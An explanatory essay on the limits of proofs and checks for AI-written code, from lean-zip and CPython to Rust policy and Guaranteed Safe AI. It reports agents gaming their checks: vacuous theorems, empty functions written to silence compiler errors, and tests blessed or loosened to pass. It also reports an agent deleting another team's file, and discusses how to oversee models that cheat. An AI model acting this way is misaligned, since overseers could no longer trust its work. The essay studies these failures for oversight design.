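The main theorem about lean-zip, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, also holds for a program that returns every file unchanged. Lean accepts this version immediately:

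```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    decompress (compress data level) = data := rfl
```

The one-word proof, `rfl`, means the two sides are equal by definition. A program that added a byte to the front of every file and later removed it would also satisfy the theorem, even though it would make every file larger.

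No compression program could meet an added requirement that the compressed file always be shorter than the original. There are eight files of three bits and only seven shorter ones (the empty file, two files of one bit and four of two bits). At least two of the eight would have to shrink to the same file, and no decompressor could return both. The same argument works for any length, since there are 2^*n* files of *n* bits and only 2^*n* − 1 shorter ones. People want the files they use, such as web pages and spreadsheets, to get smaller, but nobody has a definition of those files that a proof could rely on.

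A better condition is that the output must follow the zlib format, so that other programs can read it. This rules out the two functions above. But the format allows uncompressed blocks, which are meant for data that doesn't shrink. A program that used only these blocks would follow the format and return every original, but it would compress nothing.

The round-trip theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, but people open ZIP files from strangers. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives. When kirancodes had Claude attack the library, a fuzzer produced a 156-byte archive whose contents were listed as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). lean-zip tried to allocate more memory than the computer had and crashed. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the size of the file.

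Some theorems are true only because they assume something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests how faithfully models translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a model the deliberately wrong step "if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's translation made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, because 5 is not a whole-number power of three. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. A theorem about software has the same flaw if it assumes, say, both that a list is empty and that its first element is positive.

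Models often write formal statements that don't capture the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose graduate-level Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, models wrote Verus specifications that accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and the language models that judged these specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

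Andrews and Zhang had a similar problem in their project on CPython. They first asked their agents to prove at least one theorem about every function. The agents did, but most of the functions examined in a later review failed it, and in one file only 21% passed. A typical theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes satisfies this theorem because it never returns anything.

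The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy the theorem. In one file, it accepted none of 142 functions in the first round of review and 135 by the fifth. This is good evidence that repeated review can improve weak specifications, although an AI agent judged the improvement.

No reviewer can tell from the code alone whether a specification suits its purpose. Fedorin argues that this usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language can't help much. For example, a proof can show that a shop's software adds 20% sales tax to every order, but not that the law sets the tax at 20%.

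### Proofs about a copy of the program

A proof about a C or TypeScript program usually applies to someone's description of the program in the proof assistant's language, as the theorems about CPython do. lean-zip needs no such description because the program itself is written in Lean. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries start from the compiled instructions, which avoids translating the C code, but they still need models of the processor and Linux.

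A language model asked for a formal description of a program may describe a different program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines and uses a published method called Raft to keep them in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the Raft paper. That description passed every check, although it had little to do with etcd.

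A subtler error appeared in a description of ZooKeeper, another system that runs on several machines. The machines elect a leader by voting, and the real code keeps only each machine's latest vote. The model's version put all the votes in a set, so if a machine voted for A and then switched to B, the set would hold both votes. A proof about elections in this version might fail even though the real system works, or succeed even if it doesn't.

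In this benchmark, the best models' descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real code. A compiler would check the syntax, so the fact that a description compiles is weak evidence that it describes the right program.

Andrews and Zhang dealt with this problem by testing each copy before they let an agent prove anything about it. One of the functions calculates how many numbers are in a Python range. For a range that starts at 0, stops before 10 and goes up in steps of 3, it computes

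1 + (10 − 1 − 0) / 3 = 4

which is right, since the numbers are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The C code uses 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero when they get too large. Lean's whole numbers have no upper limit. A copy that used them could give the right count for a huge range even if the C code gave a wrong one, and a proof about the copy would then hide the bug. The agent's copy therefore imitates the C arithmetic, including the wrapping. Software runs each copy and the real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs, and any disagreement means that the copy is wrong.

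By November 2026 the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas (smaller theorems that help to prove larger ones). The 4,071 functions that had passed review made up 16% of CPython. They covered all of the grammar rules, but only 35% of the built-in types, 10% of the interpreter core and 9% of the standard library.

By the rule of three, if a copy agrees with Python on 50,000 random test inputs, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than about 0.006% of such inputs. The rule overstates this confidence if the agent corrects a copy until it passes a fixed set of tests. The theorem covers every input to the copy, but what it implies about Python is no more certain than the test evidence that the two agree.

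A copy can also include a false assumption about the environment the program runs in. The copy of Python's fast JSON encoder was built on the assumption that every request for memory succeeds, which led to a theorem that was valid for the copy but false for real Python. Andrews and Zhang call this case "the 16-terabyte string". Hardly any computer could hold a string of that size, so ordinary tests would never reach it. The researchers therefore also check each accepted theorem against real Python, and when one turns out to be false, they withdraw everything that relied on it. In the file for Python's enumerations, a single round of review reduced the number of accepted functions from 34 to 29.

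None of this casts much doubt on the project's 418 bug reports. If a failed proof suggests that some input crashes Python, anyone can check by running Python on that input. An imperfect copy is therefore much less of a problem for finding bugs than for showing that none remain. Tolmach and Klaus draw this distinction about Cherny's results.

They would rather have a program translate the code by fixed rules, ideally with a proof that the rules preserve the code's meaning, as the C compiler CompCert has. Correcting a mistake in one of those rules fixes it for every program, whereas correcting a language model's translation fixes only that translation.

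### Programs that a checker should have rejected

A perfect specification is no help if the checker accepts programs that break it. One example is the seven-year-old bug that Claude found in the Rust compiler, which Anthropic's researchers reported in August 2026.

The program that exposed the bug in Rust's borrow checker uses a table of values, in which `grid[0][i]` means the value in row 0 and column `i`. Rust finds the row first and then works out `i`. In the faulty program, a block of code takes the place of `i`. The block destroys the row, which frees the memory that holds the value, and then returns a column number. The program then creates a reference to a value that no longer exists. The compiler should have rejected this, because Rust forbids code from destroying something that the program is still using, but the borrow checker failed to detect that the program still needed the row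 after the block had run.

Faisal reports that Rust developers traced the bug to a version from April 23, 2019, when the project switched on a more precise method of tracking references. The method lets the compiler accept more harmless programs, but it also lets the compiler accept this harmful one. The bug was still open on December 3, 2026, as were about 178 similar ones.

In October, jsnell showed in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment* that safe Rust had another hole. It could put short-lived data where a type allows only data that lasts for the program's whole run. The program's cleanup code can then save a reference to that data and use it after Rust has freed the memory. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the Rust project considers accidental harm unlikely. Cleanup code normally closes files or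 frees memory, and someone would have to write it maliciously to exploit the hole.

Linux relies on the eBPF verifier to check small programs that users load into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic. These programs may well have malicious authors, and Claude found more than 100 flaws in the verifier.

One of these flaws had been in the verifier since 2020, according to the Russian news report *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026). The verifier relied on the rule that a valid memory address is never zero, but wrongly applied it to a comparison of only the last 32 bits. A 64-bit address can end in 32 zeros without being zero, just as 5,000 ends in three zeros. The verifier therefore let through a dangerous memory read, which a local user could exploit to gain more control over the computer. The kernel's developers have since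 fixed the flaw.

Proof assistants have such bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that let users prove a contradiction, and therefore any theorem (Lean, 2026). Someone had used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's users can guard against kernel bugs by rechecking proofs with a separate program, such as nanoda. But according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug in it.

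The false disproof is a serious problem for anyone who accepts proofs from strangers, but much less of one when the author is honest. Lean's normal checks catch the mistake before it reaches the kernel, so only code that sends a specially built definition straight to the kernel could trigger the flaw. An honest agent would have to write such code by accident, and its error would also have to get past any second checker. Another kernel bug, which Lean's developers had fixed six days earlier, also required a malicious program.

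### What runs beneath the proof

In Lean's logic, an array of bytes is a mathematical object that takes up no space. A running program has to keep it in memory, and the code that reserves the memory belongs to Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. For an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 2^64 − 1. If a program asks for that largest possible size, the sum is

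24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23

and the runtime is left with 23. It reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read in as much data as the file contains, so the data overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

In April 2026, kirancodes found a memory error in Lean's runtime by fuzzing lean-zip. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered it. Before the test, kirancodes had removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on code it knew had been proved correct. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the proved code. The runtime bug affected every version of Lean up to that point, and any program that let an outsider choose the size of an array could have exposed it.

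Researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2011 when they tested C compilers on random programs. As kirancodes recalls, they found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimizations but did find some in unproved parts of the compiler. In both cases the proofs held, and the faults were in parts they didn't cover.

Lean's runtime also contains a function that extracts part of a string. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a flaw in this function made Lean mark a nonsensical proof as checked, although the kernel was working properly.

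Rust programs similarly depend on the standard library, much of which contains unsafe code behind functions that are supposed to be safe to call. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to find several memory errors there, some of which a program could trigger without any unsafe code of its own. The errors arose where the library relied on other code not stopping halfway through an operation, or on users' functions or the underlying system behaving correctly. A project that bans `unsafe` in its own code still depends on these assumptions.

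A proof about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but not the processor. In 1994, people discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A proof that a program calculates interest correctly would not have guaranteed the right answer on that chip, because the proof assumes that division works. Flaws in security hardware can be harder to notice. Claude also found one in Caliptra, an open design for a chip component that checks a device's built-in software before running it. According to Antipov, an attacker could replace the software after it was checked but before it loaded. Before the developers fixed this, even a flawless proof about the approved software might have described software that never ran.

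### Shared layers are easier to repair

Supporters of proofs can reply that checkers and runtimes are shared, so one repair protects every program that uses them, and that a proof checker's kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely. The record of Lean's kernel supports them. Its developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug within about an hour of the report, and an August release collected the kernel fixes for all users. After such a fix, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new kernel, and any that depended on the bug will fail.

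People can also test and verify the checkers themselves. A public test suite from Lean has 140 tests that independent kernels should accept and 97 that they should reject. *Lean4Lean* describes a checker for Lean that is written in Lean so that its developers can prove theorems about it. They have proved parts of it correct so far, and the work has exposed one bug that could have let a false proof through.

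Rust's compiler fits this description less well. It is shared, but it is large, and the table bug was still open four months after the report. Fixing such a bug may also make the compiler reject programs that people already use. Because so many programs share the same components, one undiscovered flaw in Lean's runtime or Rust's standard library leaves thousands of them exposed at once.

The specification is the weakest layer when a proof concerns what a particular program is meant to do. Each program needs its own specification, so correcting one doesn't improve the next, and no tool can check it against what people intended. The model of the program is the second weakest layer. It is often wrong, but a fuzzer can compare it with the real program. Exploiting the known bugs in Lean's kernel required someone to construct a false proof deliberately, whereas weak and unfaithful specifications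 turned up in ordinary work by agents that had no need to cheat.

In Anthropic's experiments on finding bugs, a model also found more of them when it was told what to prove. The researchers took 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in four projects, including the database SQLite. By attempting informal proofs, the model found all 21 when it was told which rule the program was supposed to follow, but only eight when it had to work out the rule itself. This gap may be smaller with later models. Antipov reports that the number of these bugs found without hints rose from one with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 with Mythos 5.2, although newer models may also remember some of the bugs from their training.

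With Rust's memory rules, errors are more likely in the compiler and the standard library than in the rules themselves, because the language's designers wrote the rules once for everyone and millions of programs have tested them. The rules are dependable partly because they require so little. A program that compresses files and one that returns them unchanged can both satisfy them.

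## How check results are used in overseeing models

When agents write most of a company's code, the people responsible for it have to choose which parts to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at one such company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

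### The load on reviewers

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. People commented on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it. They approved roughly half without comment throughout.

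For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. A reversal also depends on someone noticing the fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code.

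Other evidence suggests that this company is not unusual. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that reviewing with AI removes the difficulty of handling this volume, although that may be because the people with the most to review are the first to adopt it.

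*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories for AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

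### What a person should still read

Jane Street hopes that proofs will replace some of this review, but how much any check can replace depends on what reviewers do. A compiler can't decide whether a change is a good idea and takes the right approach, and Nelson (2026) writes in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that deciding this is most of a reviewer's work.

*Manufacturing Backpressure in Coding Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly relies on builds, tests and type checks to catch mechanical defects, and on a model with a written list of criteria to look for misread requests and bad designs. It treats the model's verdict as advice, but argues that even a list of criteria that works 70% of the time is much better than no check.

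The table gives one way to divide the work between a gate and a person.

| Part of the change | What a gate can check | What a person should read |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside functions | it compiles, passes the tests and uses no banned features | the parts where a mistake would cost most |
| Types at boundaries between components | every call fits the type | whether the type expresses the right rule |
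| Specification | the proof establishes it | whether a useless program would also satisfy it |
| Escape hatches | their number hasn't risen | the argument that each one is safe |
| Tests | they all pass | every test that the agent deleted, loosened or gave a new expected value |
| The gate's own settings | only authorized people changed them | every change |

Suppose an agent adds refunds to a shop's software and changes 3,000 lines in 40 files. The central function takes a `PaidOrder` and an amount of money. The compiler will reject code that tries to refund an unpaid order, but it will allow a refund of $500 on a $100 order. A reviewer can see this from the one line that declares the function's types. The agent has also changed the expected result of an old test from $200 to $190. The shop may have introduced a $10 fee, or the agent may have altered the test to match a bug, and the reviewer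 has to find out which. These few lines deserve attention first because they determine how much passing the checks shows about the rest of the change.

Rust's compiler developers have rules for several of these cases. Their tests compare the compiler's error messages with saved copies, and the `--bless` option replaces those copies with whatever the compiler now prints. An agent could use this option to make any such test pass, so the Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code* tells contributors to review the differences first. It also asks them to write their own "SAFETY" comments, which explain why a piece of unsafe code is harmless. The compiler can't check that argument, so a person has to understand it.

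The tool rust-analyzer analyses Rust code for code editors. Under the Rust Project's *AI POLICY* for rust-analyzer, anyone who uses AI to change this analysis must cite the part of the compiler that justifies the change and explain how the change follows from it. The reviewer can then compare two pieces of code instead of working out Rust's rules from scratch.

An agent should be able to propose changes to the gate but not approve them. If it can edit the list of tests to run, it can remove a test it fails. Projects can require named people to approve any change to the tests, the specification or the gate's settings. The approver should preferably not be someone waiting for the agent's work, since that person has a reason to let the change through.

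### Instructions and gates

Teams often write their rules in a file that the agent reads before it starts work. Suppose an agent follows the rule "check that the user may see this record" 98% of the time, and the rule applies in 200 places. The agent will break it about four times, and the chance that it gets all 200 right is

0.98^200 ≈ 1.8%

*The Tax on the Happy Path* (2026) describes a developer who spent months watching agents read a rule, acknowledge it and then write code that broke it. The developer replaced the written rule with a gate on every pull request. The gate blocks the merge unless the agent has a permit covering every file it changed. Riskier changes also need a fresh record of the test results for that exact version of the code.

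A gate has to be compulsory, though. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026), from the same website, describes safeguards that depended on agents running a setup script first. Agents rushing to open a pull request skipped the script because it didn't help with their assigned task. The essay compares a compulsory gate to the steel bar at a parking garage entrance, which enforces the height limit whether or not drivers read the sign.

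Brooks, in *Structural Backpressure Beats Smarter Agents*, puts rules into types, as in the earlier example of `AuthorizedUser`. The essay's example is software that many companies share, where Alice must not read Bob's records. The rule has three steps:

1. The user has a valid login.
2. The user belongs to the company in question.
3. The record belongs to that company.

Each step produces a value that the next step requires, and code needs the last step's value to read a record. A person writes this rule once in a small language called Shen, and a program turns it into Go or TypeScript types. Code that skips a step won't compile, so the agent never has to see the original rule.

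This makes it hard to forget a step, but an agent could still fake one. In Brooks's rule, the third step requires a true-or-false value to be true, and an agent could write `true` there without looking up who owns the record. A person should therefore also read the code that creates these values.

### Rust's rules for AI-written code

In August 2026, five teams in the Rust project adopted a policy for the repository that contains the compiler and standard library. The repository had 1,281 open pull requests at the time. Nelson, who wrote the policy's original version, explains that a polished, well-tested pull request used to be evidence that someone had put effort into it and understood it, but that with AI it no longer is. Some contributors had also begun to offer the output of `git diff --check` as verification, though that command looks for little more than stray spaces and leftover merge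 markers.

Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, contributors may submit AI-written code only if they disclose it and meet five conditions:

- A reviewer has agreed in advance to look at it.
- It is extremely unlikely to make the compiler unsound.
- It is at least as good as other code in the project.
- It has tests for every unusual case that the author or reviewer can think of.
- The author and the reviewer both commit to understanding it fully.

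An AI tool may review the code, but its review can't replace a person's. Project members may depart from the second condition, but the policy strongly discourages this because soundness is hard to test. If more than half of the pull requests merged in six weeks are AI-written, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days. At 90%, the company that He and colleagues studied would have been far over this limit.

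These rules show that the maintainers of the Rust compiler, one of the strictest in popular use, don't accept their own code just because it compiles and passes its tests. Correctness is only part of their reason. They also want contributors to learn, stay and help maintain the project, which matters less to a company with paid staff. And a mistake in the compiler can weaken the checks on every Rust program, so the project has reason to be much more cautious than most companies.

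Most of the policy gives instructions without blocking changes that violate them, and it states that many of its clauses are unenforceable. No tool can check whether an author understands a change. The policy is meant to make people choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them.

### Passing the tests and being good enough to merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged. They reviewed the patches without knowing which were AI-written.

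The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions are partly a matter of taste. METR adjusted for this by counting 68% as a full score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 50%. Even so, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

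The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The result is still good evidence that passing tests and being fit to merge are different standards, because both were applied to the same patches.

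FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is meant to measure directly whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, including whether the code follows the project's conventions. A change scores zero if it fails any of the criteria marked as blocking.

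Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at its launch in October, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. These scores are weighted, so they don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

Many of the new criteria concern requirements that the task description leaves out. For example, a user may report a wrong discount on the shop's website, and the phone app may have the same mistake. A change that corrects only the website passes a test for the reported bug, but a maintainer would expect the agent to check the app too. Most coding benchmarks don't test for unstated requirements because they describe the task in full.

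More than 20 open-source developers worked on FrontierCode 2.0 and spent over 40 hours on each task. A project could turn some of their criteria, such as rules about style, into gates, but it can't spend 40 hours writing criteria for every change. The developers' own projects had flaws too. In 80% of the tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project had merged, and an agent checking one of those merged changes found a security flaw.

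### What accepted code shows about the model

If a program passes a sound check, it has the property that was checked, whoever wrote it. For example, a proof that a library never writes outside its memory holds even if the model that wrote the library tried to plant such a flaw, as long as the trusted base is sound. People can therefore use code from a model they don't trust, but they can rely only on the properties they have checked.

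The limits that type checking places on a program can be narrow. A Rust function whose type is to take one list of numbers and return another can also send the list over the internet, because its type doesn't cover network access. In Haskell, a function of that type can't do this unless it uses a feature that bypasses the type system's restrictions. A company can get similar protection for a Rust program by running it in a sandbox without a network connection.

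Accepted code shows much less about the model's aims. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model cheats whenever cheating works. If the gate blocks every cheat and the model does honest work as well as any other, its code passes as often as an honest model's, and the overseer should still think 10% after seeing it pass. With a weak gate, a pass can even count against the model. If an honest model passes a hard test 25% of the time and a cheating one always passes, a single pass raises the probability of a cheat to

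0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 31%

Rejected attempts often reveal more about a model than the code that passes. Jarred Sumner could see how Claude had understood its goal from the empty functions it wrote to silence Bun's compiler errors, even though those functions never reached the finished program. Overseers should record such attempts where other agents can't see and copy them. They should also give models tasks on which cheating is possible and detectable, which is how cheating rates are measured.

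Requiring code to pass checks also doesn't control what an agent does while writing it. In Gray Swan's test, the agent that deleted another team's file could then have submitted a perfect program, and a proof about that program would not have covered the deletion. People have to limit such actions separately, by restricting which files and passwords the agent can use and by monitoring the commands it runs.

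### Proofs about everything an AI does

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending proofs from software to an AI system's effects on the world. In their approach, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a mathematical world model predicts what the system's outputs will cause. A verifier then checks that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

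For an AI system that controls the cooling in a chemical plant, the specification might require the temperature to stay below 50 degrees. The world model would describe how the temperature responds to each valve, and the verifier would accept only settings that it can prove keep the temperature below that limit.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody has to understand the AI system or trust its aims. Tests can't provide the same assurance, because a model might recognise a test and behave differently in real use, and an attacker might find an input that no tester tried. Other fields require more than tests for dangerous systems. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit better theory with reducing the rate to under 0.4%. A written specification would also let the public debate which risks are acceptable, and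 rival companies or countries could check a proof without trusting each other.

Critics reply that the hard part is describing the world. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

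Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

If a model takes one step per second and each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 96% over an hour but only 42% over a day. A guarantee that covers a long period therefore requires an extremely reliable model.

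*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later reply by one of the paper's co-authors, argues that a world model can be true without being exact. The plant's model only has to be right that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, not predict what it will be. Guarantees can also cover short periods. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverged. The reply argues that the approach deserves serious investment alongside other methods, but does not promise that it will succeed.

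These answers are convincing for the chemical plant, because engineers can measure the temperature and shut the plant down safely. They are much weaker for a chatbot that gives medical or political advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful" advice is hard to define, and no backup system can take advice back once someone has acted on it. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, an accurate world model must be possible. Even if that is true, people might not be able to understand the model well enough to check it.

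Since 2024, AI has made verifying software far less work, as Claude's proofs about 123 libraries show. The world model used in those proofs described a processor and parts of Linux, which people had designed and documented, but nobody has a comparable description of a person who asks a chatbot for advice.
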